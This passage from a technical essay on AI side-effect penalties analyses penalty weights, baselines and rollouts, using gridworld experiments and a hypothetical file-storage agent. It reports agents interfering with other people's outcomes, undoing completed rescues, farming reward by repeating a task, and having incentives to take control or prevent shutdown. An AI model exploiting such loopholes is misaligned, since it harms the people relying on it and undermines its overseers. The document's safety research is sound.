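The 20% threshold is needed because an agent may choose a plan that only risks harm. For example, a plan might earn the full reward of 1 and have a 15% chance of a harm that scores 0.5. At $\lambda = 10$, its penalised reward is $1 - 10 \times 0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so the agent prefers it to doing nothing. If the chance of harm is 25%, the penalised reward is $-0.25$ and the agent does nothing instead. A much lower weight is enough if the agent knows the outcome of every plan. Any $\lambda$ above $B/\kappa$, which is 2 here, then makes the penalty for a harmful plan larger than any reward the agent could earn from it.

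The argument rests on five premises:

1. The comparison world is safe, and the agent pays no penalty for staying in it.
2. The reward that the agent can gain over doing nothing has an upper bound, $B$.
3. Every serious harm raises the score by at least a known amount, $\kappa$.
4. The agent computes the score accurately.
5. The agent can't gain influence that the score misses.

Without the last two, the ceiling still applies to the number the agent calculates, but that number may have little to do with what happens in the world.

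### Bounding the reward

The designer has the most control over premise 2. Suppose the storage agent earns one point per gigabyte freed, and the company has 50,000 gigabytes of files. $B$ is then up to 50,000, and at $\lambda = 10$ the ceiling is 5,000. The relative reachability of a single state never exceeds 1, so this ceiling rules out practically nothing. If the agent instead earns a single point for freeing 200 gigabytes and nothing for freeing more, $B$ is 1 and the ceiling is 0.1.

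Armstrong and Levinstein, who bounded their task score for this reason, added that a score close to the bound should not be too hard to reach. An agent that can get nearly the full score by ordinary means has little left to gain from extreme ones. Their "Twenty billion questions" measure is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1, although they wrote that the penalty has no upper bound. Unless the penalty weight is larger than the most the agent can gain on its task, that gain may still outweigh the maximum penalty.

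A limit on the reward per step is much weaker than a limit on the total. With a discount factor of 0.996, an agent that can earn up to one point per step can collect up to $1/(1-0.996) = 250$ points. To keep the probability of a harm with $\kappa = 0.5$ at 0.2, $\lambda$ would then have to be 2,500. It is safest to put the cap in the reward function. If the designer only estimates how much a legitimate clean-up could earn, an agent that finds a way to count the same gigabyte twice will exceed the estimate.

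Whether a weight of $\lambda = 10$ is strict or lenient depends on the units of the reward. Turner and colleagues proved that multiplying the task reward and $\lambda$ by the same number leaves the optimal AUP policy unchanged.

### What the ceiling costs

A task with reward $g$ and unavoidable impact $m$ is worth doing only if

$$g > \lambda m$$

At $\lambda = 10$ and a reward of 1, the agent will do only tasks with an unavoidable impact below 0.1. In the small world with two vases and a door, it would open the door, which scores about 0.045. But the storage agent would not delete even one file that has no copy, because the first such deletion scores 0.5 under undiscounted relative reachability.

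Combining this condition with the ceiling shows how much the operator is asking of the measure. To guarantee that the probability of serious harm is at most $p$, she needs $\lambda \ge B/(p\kappa)$. To get a task done that earns the full $B$, she needs $\lambda < B/m$. Both are possible only if

$$m < p\,\kappa$$

For a guarantee of 1%, the useful work's score $m$ must be less than a hundredth of $\kappa$, the score of the mildest serious harm. Relative reachability with equal weights cannot meet this condition for the signing key, because it doesn't distinguish the key from a blurred snapshot. If the agent can predict outcomes with certainty, $m$ only has to be smaller than $\kappa$.

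Researchers have raised this worry more generally. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one answer quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who thinks it is hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful things. He expected a strong trade-off between the first two aims and usefulness. According to another answer, a measure dominated by things people don't care about, such as the positions of air molecules, would penalise harmless actions along with harmful ones. In the formula, $m$ would be about as large as $\kappa$. Lindner and colleagues expect the same in environments where even an ordinary movement has large knock-on effects. The agent there does nothing unless $\lambda$ is small, in which case the penalty may not prevent side effects.

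The AUP gridworlds show how a penalty can work without being a ceiling. The agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal, and the default weight was $\lambda = 0.67$, so the penalty would cancel that point only at an impact score of $1/0.67$, or about 1.49. Losing the ability to collect anything for any auxiliary goal scores only 1, so even if the agent lost every option the measure covers, the penalty would be smaller than the reward.

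In fact, the agent lost all of them every time it succeeded. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could receive no reward for any auxiliary goal, so it incurred the full penalty of 0.67 and kept 0.33. Setting the ceiling below total loss requires $\lambda$ above 1, but Turner and colleagues note that the agent then never reaches the goal, because finishing would give it a negative reward. No value of $\lambda$ in these experiments could therefore both let the agent finish the task and set a meaningful ceiling.

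The agent still avoided pushing the crate into the corner, because finishing incurred a penalty on either route and the destructive route added to it. This behaviour is useful but depends on a better route being available. A designer could also exempt the end of the episode from the penalty, which would remove this particular conflict.

### Constraints and penalties

The obvious alternative is to make the ceiling a constraint, so that the agent maximises its task reward subject to $I(\pi) \le \varepsilon$. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for doing this in deep learning whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. They point out that a penalty weight sets how much of the objective to trade for a reduction in the penalised quantity, and the level of that quantity is whatever results from this trade-off.

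Their simplest example has one variable, $x$, between 0 and 90 degrees. The aim is to minimise $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some level $\varepsilon$. Here $\cos x$ can be read as the share of the work left undone and $\sin x$ as the impact. The agent has done nothing at 0 degrees, and by 90 degrees it has finished the work and had the maximum impact of 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the best choice is 30 degrees, which leaves 87% of the work undone.

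No penalty weight makes the agent choose the compromise at 30 degrees. If the agent minimises $\cos x + \lambda \sin x$, it goes to 90 degrees for every $\lambda$ below 1 and stays at 0 for every $\lambda$ above 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the two extremes tie with a total of 1, while 30 degrees gives 1.37. The ceiling $B/\lambda$ is correct for every $\lambda$, but it doesn't help, because it lies above the maximum impact when $\lambda$ is below 1, and the agent does nothing anyway when $\lambda$ is above 1.

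The reason is that in this example each further unit of impact produces more finished work than the one before. With diminishing returns, a suitable weight does exist. Lindner and colleagues describe $\lambda$ in this case as a Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which the penalised problem and a constrained problem have the same solution. It equals the extra reward the agent would gain from a small rise in the ceiling, divided by the size of that rise. But to find this weight, the designer has to know how reward and impact trade off near the ceiling, which, as Ramirez and colleagues note, practically means solving the constrained problem first.

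*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a reinforcement learning example in which no weighted sum of rewards leads to the best policy that satisfies the constraints. To see how this can happen, suppose an agent can either do nothing or do a job with a reward of 1 and an impact of 1, and its average impact must not exceed 0.5. Its best policy is to toss a coin and do the job half the time. With a penalty instead of the limit, it always does the job if $\lambda$ is below 1 and never does it if $\lambda$ is above 1. At exactly 1 it is indifferent, so it has no reason to do the job exactly half the time. An operator should also be wary of limits on averages, because this one allows the full impact in half of all runs.

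Ramirez and colleagues also object that a penalty is easy to weaken without anyone noticing. Raising a ceiling from 0.1 to 0.2 is a visible decision, but lowering $\lambda$ from 10 to 5 can pass for routine tuning, even though it also doubles $B/\lambda$. They accept penalties for soft preferences. A penalty also suits the agent that Turner and colleagues studied, which learns its true objective only after a delay.

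A penalty can also start only at the ceiling. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the running total of costs to the state, so the agent always knows how much it has used. Costs are free up to a cap, $c_{\max}$. Once a run exceeds the cap, the agent pays $\lambda$ times the whole total, including the part below the cap. If $\Psi^*$ is the best expected reward without any cap and $\overline{\Psi}$ is the best expected reward when no run may exceed it, then

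$$\lambda \;\ge\; \frac{\Psi^* - \overline{\Psi}}{\alpha\, c_{\max}}$$

guarantees that the optimal agent exceeds the cap with a probability of at most $\alpha$. This has the same form as the earlier limit on serious harm, with the cap in place of $\kappa$. The numerator is usually smaller than $B$, because it compares the unconstrained agent with one that works within the cap instead of with an idle one.

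With a cap just below 0.5, a reward gap of 1 and an $\alpha$ of 0.2, the required weight is again about 10. A task with an unavoidable impact of 0.3 now incurs no penalty, whereas the ordinary penalty would subtract 3 points. But the agent has no reason to avoid needless damage that stays under the cap. Jiang and colleagues intended their result for quantities such as an electric car's energy use, so applying it to an impact measure still depends on premises 3 to 5.

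### Lowering the weight by hand

If nobody knows the right penalty weight, an operator can start with one so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues suggested this for AUP to reduce the risk of deploying an agent that isn't conservative enough. Armstrong and Levinstein had already described the procedure and thought it unsafe. The agent might do nothing through a million small reductions, and the next reduction might take it past the safe range into dangerous behaviour.

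Whether a safe range exists depends on the plans available. Suppose the storage agent has a careful plan with reward 0.8 and impact 0.05, and a reckless plan with reward 1 and impact 0.5. The careful plan beats doing nothing when $\lambda$ is below $0.8/0.05 = 16$, and it beats the reckless plan when $\lambda$ is above $0.2/0.45 \approx 0.44$. An operator who starts at 100 and keeps halving the weight reaches the careful plan at 12.5. Halving can't skip the safe range, because its upper end is more than twice its lower end.

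Suppose instead that nearly all the old files are unique, so the careful plan earns only 0.3 and has an impact of 0.2. It then beats doing nothing only when $\lambda$ is below 1.5, while the reckless plan does so whenever $\lambda$ is below 2. Even if $\lambda$ falls very gradually, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to deleting the signing key. Armstrong and Levinstein feared that such jumps could be common, because people might notice and discuss the mere fact that a powerful AI had done anything, which could affect policy and the future of AI.

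The operator can use the earlier calculation to decide when to stop lowering $\lambda$. With $B = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, a certain harm can become worthwhile only when $\lambda$ falls below 2. If the agent is still idle at 2, the measure doesn't separate the task from the harm well enough, and lowering $\lambda$ further is dangerous. But she can use this rule only if she knows $\kappa$. Otherwise she has to judge from the agent's behaviour whether it is still safe, and Naiff and Goel point out that an agent may foresee long-term effects that people don't. The company, for example, would not notice that its signing key was gone until the next software update.

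Searching for the right penalty weight takes a lot of computation even when mistakes are harmless. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, designers who wanted a neural network with half of its parameters set to zero had to train it seven times to find a weight that came within one percentage point of that target. With an impact penalty, every trial with too low a weight may also do damage, so the trials should be run in a simulation. Jiang and colleagues lower the weight by 5% at a time during training, but only while the worst recent run stays within the cap. Other methods adjust the weight automatically while the agent is in use.

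In some experiments, side-effect penalties have made agents less useful without making them safer. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tested a simple penalty at different strengths in a video-game-like world where agents build or remove patterns of cells. The penalty almost always made the agents worse at their tasks, and no single strength was clearly best. In one difficult task, even fairly mild penalties almost completely stopped the agent from finding the exit, and its safety score didn't improve.

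*RLVP* (2026) describes how training can lead to this. While an agent still fails every attempt at a task, the penalty is often the only signal it can learn from, and the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to stop acting. The paper recommends penalising specific bad actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command, and never penalising lack of progress. An impact measure penalises change in general rather than listed actions, so the pull towards inaction is probably stronger. This pull also follows directly from premise 1, because the ceiling requires that doing nothing is never penalised.

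### Many small steps

The ceiling $B/\lambda$ applies to the total over a run rather than to each action, because an agent could easily get around a per-action limit by splitting a large change into many small ones. If the world changes only when the agent acts, splitting doesn't reduce the total, since the losses along the way add up to at least the loss between the start and the end. Apart from discounting, deleting 640 files one at a time therefore scores at least as high as deleting the whole folder at once.

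The opposite problem is that harmless steps use up the allowance. If each action is compared with doing nothing for one step, opening the door in the small world scores 0.045, and so does closing it again. With a ceiling of 0.1, the agent could move the door only twice and could not finish a job that needs a third movement. If every state is instead compared with the start of the run, a vase broken at step 10 of a 100-step run counts 91 times, while one broken at the last step counts once, so an agent that has to break a vase gets a smaller penalty by waiting.

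Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, proposed a distance-impact penalty that avoids both problems. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the actual state and the baseline at step $t$, with $d_0 = 0$. At each step the agent pays for the change in this distance, $\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t$, and gets a refund if the distance shrinks. Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted terms cancel:

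$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left( \gamma d_{t+1} - d_t \right) \;=\; \gamma^T d_T - d_0 \;=\; \gamma^T d_T$$

The total penalty depends only on the final deviation. The agent can open and close the door any number of times without adding to the penalty, provided the door ends up closed, and splitting a deletion into smaller steps does not change the penalty. In gridworld tests, the penalty prevented side effects and still allowed the agent to complete its task.

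However, the agent incurs no penalty for damage it repairs before the end of the run. If the storage agent moves the company's archive to slow storage on the morning of an audit and moves it back in the evening, the final deviation is zero, even though the auditors never saw the files. Because undoing a change lowers the penalty, the agent also has an incentive to undo changes that people wanted, if the baseline is a world without them.

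The factor $\gamma^T$ creates another loophole, because an agent that controls when the run ends can reduce its penalty by delaying. At $\gamma = 0.996$, a deviation at the end of a 1,000-step run counts for only about 2% of its size. An ordinary discounted penalty has a similar weakness, because harm late in a run counts for less and $\kappa$ shrinks accordingly. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by dividing each penalty by the discount at that step.

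None of these totals carries over to the next run. If the operator starts the storage agent afresh on each of 250 working days, and each run has an independent 1% chance of serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm in the year is about 92%. Armstrong and Levinstein noticed a similar problem with a series of low-impact AIs whose decisions add up to a large impact. They suggested making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but called this a patch for one particular issue. For repeated runs of one agent, the operator could keep a running total like that of Jiang and colleagues from day to day, with a single allowance for the year.

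## Choosing the world to compare with

The ceiling $B/\lambda$ holds only if the agent can stay in the comparison world safely and without penalty. Researchers have mostly used three baselines. One penalizes an idle agent, and under the other two, a disaster can count as the normal course of events.

### Three baselines and a fourth world

Let $s_t^{(k)}$ be the state at step $t$ if the agent follows its own policy for the first $k$ steps and then does nothing. In this notation, which comes from Krakovna and colleagues, the three baselines are

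$$\text{starting state: } s'_t = s_0 \qquad \text{inaction: } s'_t = s_t^{(0)} \qquad \text{stepwise inaction: } s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$$

Suppose the storage agent starts work at nine. By noon it has deleted 640 files, and the company's staff have uploaded 300 new ones. The starting-state baseline is the set of files at nine. The inaction baseline is that set plus the 300 uploads. The stepwise inaction baseline is the current set of files plus the last one the agent deleted. The other 639 files are missing from both this baseline and the current set, so the agent is no longer penalized for deleting them.

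Armstrong and Levinstein had in mind a different world from any of these, one in which the agent was never deployed. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. An employee might have cleared the storage on Monday if the company had no agent, but if it has an agent that does nothing, everyone waits for the agent and the storage fills up. The no-op is also easier to study, because an agent can try it and observe the result, while nobody can observe what a company would have done without its agent.

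### Paying for somebody else's lunch

In a gridworld called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's moves. A customer eats the sushi if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it gets there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

With the starting-state baseline, agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi away from the customer. The sushi was uneaten at the start, so once the customer eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it and is penalised for the loss. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, meaning that the agent stops changes it did not cause in order to keep its own penalty low. On their scale, where 1 is the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 is the unwanted behaviour the room was designed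 to detect, these agents scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

The cruder unreachability penalty passed the test only by accident. The belt moves no matter what the agent does, so the agent can never restore the starting state and always receives the maximum penalty. Krakovna said on AXRP that this was an artefact of the gridworld.

Interference also weakens the ceiling. If an idle agent pays for a total impact of $I(\varnothing)$, then an agent that does at least as well as the idle one satisfies

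$$I(\pi) \;\le\; I(\varnothing) + \frac{B}{\lambda}$$

Suppose the lost sushi scores 0.5 at each of the last ten steps, so $I(\varnothing) = 5$. With $B = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$, the ceiling is 5.1 instead of 0.1. The agent can avoid up to 50 points of penalty by taking the sushi, which is fifty times the most it can earn from the task. A storage agent with this baseline would have a similar reason to lock out a colleague who deletes a customer's records at the customer's request. In a busy environment, taking control may be the surest way to keep everything as it was. Krakovna warned that an agent with an interference incentive might take control to stop people from using up options.

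With either of the other two baselines, the customer eats the sushi in the comparison world too, so the agent gets no penalty for it. Agents with these baselines scored close to 1.

### A vase rescued and then broken

The inaction baseline causes trouble when the agent's task is to prevent something. In the Vase gridworld, which runs for 20 steps, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks at the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off the belt. Agents that combined the inaction baseline with discounted relative reachability took the vase off, collected the points and then put it back on the belt, where it broke. This behavior is called offsetting. These agents also scored 0.

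A world with only two states, vase intact and vase broken, shows why. In the comparison world the agent did nothing, so the vase is already broken and the broken state has a reachability of 1. From the rescued state, the agent needs, say, three steps to get the vase broken, so at $\gamma_r = 0.99$ the broken state has a reachability of $0.99^3 \approx 0.970$. Averaged over the two states, the loss is about 0.015 per step. This is small, but the agent already has its 50 points and nothing else to gain, so with enough steps left, any positive penalty weight makes it worthwhile to break the vase.

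Undiscounted reachability removes this incentive. The agent can still break the vase at any time, so no state has become less reachable and the score is 0. If the measure also counts gains in reachability, the incentive returns and is much stronger. The intact state is reachable after the rescue but not in the comparison world, which adds 0.5 to the score at every step. In the experiments, every penalty that counted both gains and losses led to offsetting under the inaction baseline.

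Turner and colleagues tested AUP on the same two incentives. In their Interference room, a pallet moves towards a person, and the agent should let it pass. In Offset, the agent earns one point for rescuing a vase from a belt. The table compares their AUP results with Krakovna and colleagues' results for discounted relative reachability.

| Baseline | Sushi, scaled score | Vase, scaled score | Interference, AUP | Offset, AUP |
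|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | close to 1 | stops the pallet | leaves the vase safe |
| Inaction | close to 1 | 0 | lets the pallet pass | puts the vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | close to 1 | close to 1 | lets the pallet pass | leaves the vase safe |

The two teams found the same pattern with different measures, which is good evidence that the baseline causes these behaviours. It is weaker evidence about how any baseline would perform outside a gridworld. Krakovna and colleagues used tabular agents, which keep a separate entry for every state they encounter, and gave them a perfect simulator for the outcome of each no-op. Turner and colleagues compared baselines using agents that planned nine steps ahead with perfect models.

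Turner and colleagues connect each baseline to an assumption about how the environment comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline fits an environment that people have arranged to their liking. The inaction baseline fits one where processes already under way will bring about what people want. The stepwise baseline assumes that people keep responding to what the agent does, so whatever would happen next without the agent is acceptable. This assumption is the most doubtful if nobody has noticed what the agent did.

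### Harm that arrives later

The stepwise baseline has an obvious gap. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, nothing the agent could do would save it, so a broken vase is already part of the comparison world. To close the gap, both teams use inaction rollouts, which are simulated futures in which the agent does nothing further:

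1. The simulator applies the agent's latest action and gives the actual state, $s_t$.
2. It goes back one step and applies the no-op instead, which gives the baseline state, $s'_t$.
3. It continues from both states with no-ops only.
4. The deviation measure compares the two futures.

Turner and colleagues compared the futures at a single later moment, the ninth time step of the run. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every step, with less weight on later ones. In place of the value of a state for a goal $x$, they use its rollout value:

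$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later. The agent could take the vase off until then, so the intact state has a value of 1 for two steps and 0 afterward. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the rollout value is $0.1 \times (1 + 0.9) = 0.19$, compared with 1 if the agent had left the vase alone. The loss is 0.81, or $\gamma^2$. In general, a loss that arrives $k$ steps later counts for $\gamma^k$ of its full size.

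This weighting barely penalizes slow harm. If the storage agent sets a rule that deletes the company's archive after thirty days, and a step lasts one minute, the deletion is 43,200 steps away. Even at $\gamma = 0.999$, its weight is below $10^{-18}$. A comparison at one fixed moment misses every effect that comes after it. To cap serious harm, the rollout must last at least until the slowest harm appears, and the discount factor must still give that harm weight.

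A rollout with no further actions also misjudges any action that needs a follow-up. As Lindner and colleagues put it, the agent can jump, but in the rollout it can't plan its landing. A car that pulls out of a parking space and then freezes will probably crash, so the agent is penalized for a crash when it pulls out, even though it would have steered to avoid one. Once the car is moving, both simulated futures include the crash, so the agent gets no further penalty for causing one.

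Lindner and colleagues suggest rollouts in which the agent keeps following its current policy. This would remove the penalty for the jump, but the score would then depend on whether the agent carries out the follow-up.

### The open door

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues used the following example to argue against the stepwise baseline they had favoured earlier. An agent has to open the door of the house to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent should close the door on its way out.

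If the broken vase counts as one unit of impact, then with stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent receives a penalty of one unit when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the simulated future. Closing the door afterwards does not remove this penalty. Once the agent is outside, the default is an open door and a broken vase, so walking away adds no penalty. Closing the door saves the vase, which is a change from the default, so AUP's absolute difference adds a second unit. A measure that counts only losses adds no penalty for closing the door, but the agent still has no reason to take the extra step.

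With the inaction baseline, the comparison world is the house with its door shut and its vase intact. An agent that leaves the door open receives a penalty of one unit at every step after the vase breaks, and it can avoid the whole penalty by closing the door. But closing the door is offsetting, because the agent undoes the effect of its own earlier action, as it did when it put the rescued vase back on the belt.

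So the designer faces a trade-off. A baseline that restarts at every step removes the agent's incentive to undo useful work, but also its incentive to clean up. A baseline that runs from the start of the job preserves both. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish good offsetting from bad by whether the effect is part of the task. The agent should close the door, since opening it was only a means of getting to the shop, but should not undo the rescue of the vase, which was the purpose of the task.

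### The future-tasks method

The same 2020 paper gives a precise test for interference, which removes the task reward and leaves only the reward or penalty for side effects. If any policy then earns more than the baseline policy, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

In the simplest example, the sushi is either on the belt or eaten. If the agent does nothing, a customer eats the sushi, which can't be undone, but the agent can also keep it on the belt. Suppose the agent earns a reward for being able to carry out tasks that people might set next, each of which is to reach one of these two states. Keeping the sushi on the belt preserves both options, while letting the customer eat it reaches the eaten state sooner. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent interferes unless a task that requires the sushi to be eaten is at least 100 times as likely as one that requires it to be on the belt.

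The future-tasks method removes this incentive with an imaginary reference agent. After $T$ steps of the real task, the method runs the baseline policy from the start for the same $T$ steps, which gives the state $s'_T$. It then draws a possible future task $i$, such as putting the sushi on a shelf. The real agent would start on this task from $s_T$ and the reference agent from $s'_T$. Whichever arrives first has to wait for the other, and only then does the real agent earn its reward. With $N_i(s)$ as the number of steps needed from state $s$, the value of the task is

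$$V_i(s_T, s'_T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max\left(N_i(s_T),\; N_i(s'_T)\right)}\right]$$

If the reference agent needs three steps and the real agent needs five, the value is $\gamma^5$. If the real agent needs only one, the value is still $\gamma^3$, so the real agent gains nothing by being better placed than the baseline. In the world where the agent did nothing, the customer has eaten the sushi and the reference agent never finishes the task. The task's value is then 0 whatever the real agent does, so the real agent has no reason to save the dish. The proof that no policy can beat the baseline uses the same fact, that the larger of the two step counts is always at least the reference agent's own.

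In Sushi, an agent that earned the future-task reward interfered once in every run without a reference agent and never with one. A version that estimated the values with a small neural network interfered 0.64 times per run without the reference agent and 0.05 times with it. Adding the reference agent did not change the number of side effects in the other four rooms. The agents also learned what the no-op does from their own experience, which worked about as well as using an exact model.

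The proof covers only deterministic worlds. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and should not break the vase in the other 90%. To tell the cases apart, it needs to know what would have happened this time. In a simulation, it can find out by replaying the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulation.

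### Rewarding the finished state

The future-tasks method starts its baseline at the beginning of the task, so the agent can still gain by undoing its own work. Krakovna and colleagues propose allowing offsetting in general and using the task's reward to discourage the agent from undoing the task. In the Vase room, the agent would earn a point for every step the vase is intact instead of a single reward for rescuing it, so it would lose reward by putting the vase back.

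The original reward was poor. Krakovna said on AXRP that in an early version of the room, the agent kept putting the vase on the belt and taking it off again to collect more points. She stopped this by making sure the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to the proposal:

- The states after a task is complete can contain side effects too. A reward high enough to keep the agent from undoing its work may also be high enough to make it ignore them.
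- Many tasks have no single finished state, and the agent collects its reward bit by bit.
- An agent that goes on earning after the job is done has a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

The proposal also makes it harder to bound the reward. If the agent used to get one point for the rescue and now gets one at every step, $B$ is up to 250 times as large at $\gamma = 0.996$, and the ceiling on impact at the same penalty weight rises by the same factor.

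The wanted effects of a task can also extend far beyond what a reward function specifies. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, gave the example of an AI that finds a cure for cancer. People then live longer and do things they would not have done otherwise, and no designer can list these when specifying which states count as finishing the task. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and was unsure whether it was feasible.

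Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent may reverse anything except what follows from the goal. It may not undo the longer lives that follow from the cure, but it may close the door, because the broken vase doesn't follow from buying food. This separates the two cases correctly, but it requires an accurate graph of the environment, and they leave open how to extend it to tasks without a distinct goal state.

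Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the baseline restarts every $\tau$ steps. The agent plans over that period and compares the result with doing nothing for the same period. If the period is long enough to include leaving the house, the agent has a reason to close the door. Once the baseline restarts, the agent has no reason to reverse what it did in earlier periods. Naiff and Goel regard late reversals as more dangerous because other people may have made decisions based on the change. But harm that appears after the period ends is still not penalized, so the choice of $\tau$ determines both how much useful work the agent may undo and how much slow harm the penalty misses.

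### When doing nothing does harm

All of these repairs depend on the assumption that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues noticed an exception in their first paper. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, a no-op at almost any moment leads to a crash. With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. The same applies to any damage no worse than a crash, provided the measure counts only losses.

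If the measure also counts gains, it can penalize the agent for preventing a crash. Suppose every auxiliary goal gives one point for each step in which the car is running, with $\gamma = 0.996$. If the agent does nothing at the bend, it collects one last point and the car crashes, so $Q(s,\varnothing) = 1$. If it steers, it can collect 250. PENALTY divided by SCALE is then $249/1$, and at the default weight of $\lambda = 0.67$ the agent loses about 167 points for steering. If completing the journey earns it one point, the agent scores higher by letting the car crash.

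AUP doesn't distinguish this case from the off-switch case, where a no-op also ends the run and an action keeps it going. A designer can add a large penalty for crashing to the task reward, but then the designer has to specify one more harm in advance.

The inaction baseline can be unsafe on the road too. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes over from a human driver while the car is moving, so the baseline world, in which the agent never acts, ends in a crash. Amodei and colleagues had made a similar point about a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box.

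The 2020 paper defends such baselines as representing only what happens by default. Bad outcomes of the default don't count as side effects because the agent didn't cause them. This is reasonable when a customer eats sushi, but less convincing when the agent itself drove the car into the bend. Limiting harm also takes more than dividing blame fairly. The limit ensures only that the agent won't do much worse than the comparison world, so Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to represent a safe policy.

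Amodei and colleagues suggested replacing the no-op with a policy known to be safe though not very good, and then improving on it. For a car, this might mean slowing down and pulling over. Krakovna and colleagues considered "following the road" but thought such a baseline would be hard to define without reference to the particular task.

### People who depend on the agent

A baseline that was safe on the first day can become unsafe or meaningless during deployment. Suppose the storage agent also makes the company's nightly backups, and after a few months the staff stop making their own. Under stepwise inaction, the agent can skip tonight's backup without penalty, because skipping it is the no-op. It can keep skipping backups every night until the company has no recent one.

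The inaction baseline should catch this, since the staff would have kept making backups if the agent had never made any. But to compute the penalty after a year, the agent has to simulate the year the company would have had if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna said on AXRP that when an agent acts continuously, this comparison world drifts further from the real one until it hardly seems relevant. She considered restarting the baseline whenever the agent completes a subtask, but called that ad hoc.

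Restarting the comparison can also lower the standard. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a baseline value, $V^{\varnothing}$, as how well things would go by people's own preferences if nobody deployed the agent. Anything below this value counts as detrimental. Instead of modelling the world without the agent as one where the agent takes no-ops, the paper gives it separate transition probabilities, which can include what people would keep doing. The comparison starts from the state of the world when the agent becomes available.

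On the first day, the company without the agent makes its own backups. If the operator replaces the agent after a year and restarts the comparison, the company no longer knows how to make them. Going without an agent is now much worse than before, so a new agent can do a poor job and still do better than the baseline. Marklund and colleagues offer their definition as a tool for analysing catastrophic risk, and an agent could not calculate $V^{\varnothing}$ without knowing what people value. An operator could still use the idea to judge whether her baseline remains acceptable.

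### A no-op for a deployed agent

Gridworlds come with a no-op, but the operator of a deployed agent has to choose one. She could have the agent pause, hand over to a person or roll back its work. Suppose an agent moves an online shop's orders from an old database to a new one. It closes the shop, copies the records, connects the shop to the new database and reopens it. The effect of each no-op depends on when the agent takes it.

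| Moment | Pause | Hand over | Roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shop closes | nothing changes | nothing changes | nothing to undo |
| Halfway through copying | shop stays closed | shop stays closed until someone takes over | shop reopens on the old database |
| A day after reopening | shop keeps running | shop keeps running | shop loses a day of orders |

If the no-op is a pause, the agent receives no penalty for harm that waiting would also cause. It could abandon the job halfway through the copying and leave the shop closed without adding to its stepwise penalty.

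Handing over works better if somebody competent is available. If the person on call takes forty minutes to respond, the comparison world includes forty minutes of a closed shop and then whatever that person decides to do, which the agent has to predict. The agent's earlier steps also affect how well the handover would go. If it keeps no record of which orders it has copied, the person who takes over may well lose some, and under stepwise inaction the agent can then lose the same orders itself without extra penalty, as in the open door example.

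Rolling back is the safest choice halfway through the copying, but a day later it is the most harmful. It also can't take back a confirmation email or a payment, so it never fully restores the world from before the job. Like a baseline of inaction from the start, a rollback baseline gives the agent a reason to undo changes that customers already rely on.

No single choice is safe in all three rows, so the no-op would have to vary with the situation. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* allows a different baseline action for each state, which may be deferring, doing nothing or whatever does least harm on a known metric. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the older solution, stepwise inaction, for the same reasons Turner and colleagues gave in 2019. It penalizes the agent only once for each action and never for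 doing nothing.

A baseline that varies with the situation can be safe where a fixed one is not, but someone has to know which fallback is safe at each moment. For the migration, the operator has to recognise that a closed shop is worse than an old database, and that a day later lost orders are worse than either. She can do this for a procedure she understands, but she would have to leave the choice to the agent for steps that nobody anticipated.

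## Whether every serious harm raises the score

A safe baseline gives no protection against a harm that doesn't raise the score. The limit on the probability of serious harm, $B/(\lambda\kappa)$, assumes that every serious harm raises the score by at least $\kappa$, including harms nobody anticipated. An impact measure can be a general limit if this assumption is true, but otherwise it resembles a list of caps whose contents nobody can easily read.

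### Why a disaster should register

The argument that every serious harm raises the score extends the explanation of why random auxiliary goals worked. Curing malaria and winning yacht races both take money, energy and time, so an event that destroys these resources should change many attainable utilities at once, even if people have none of the auxiliary goals.

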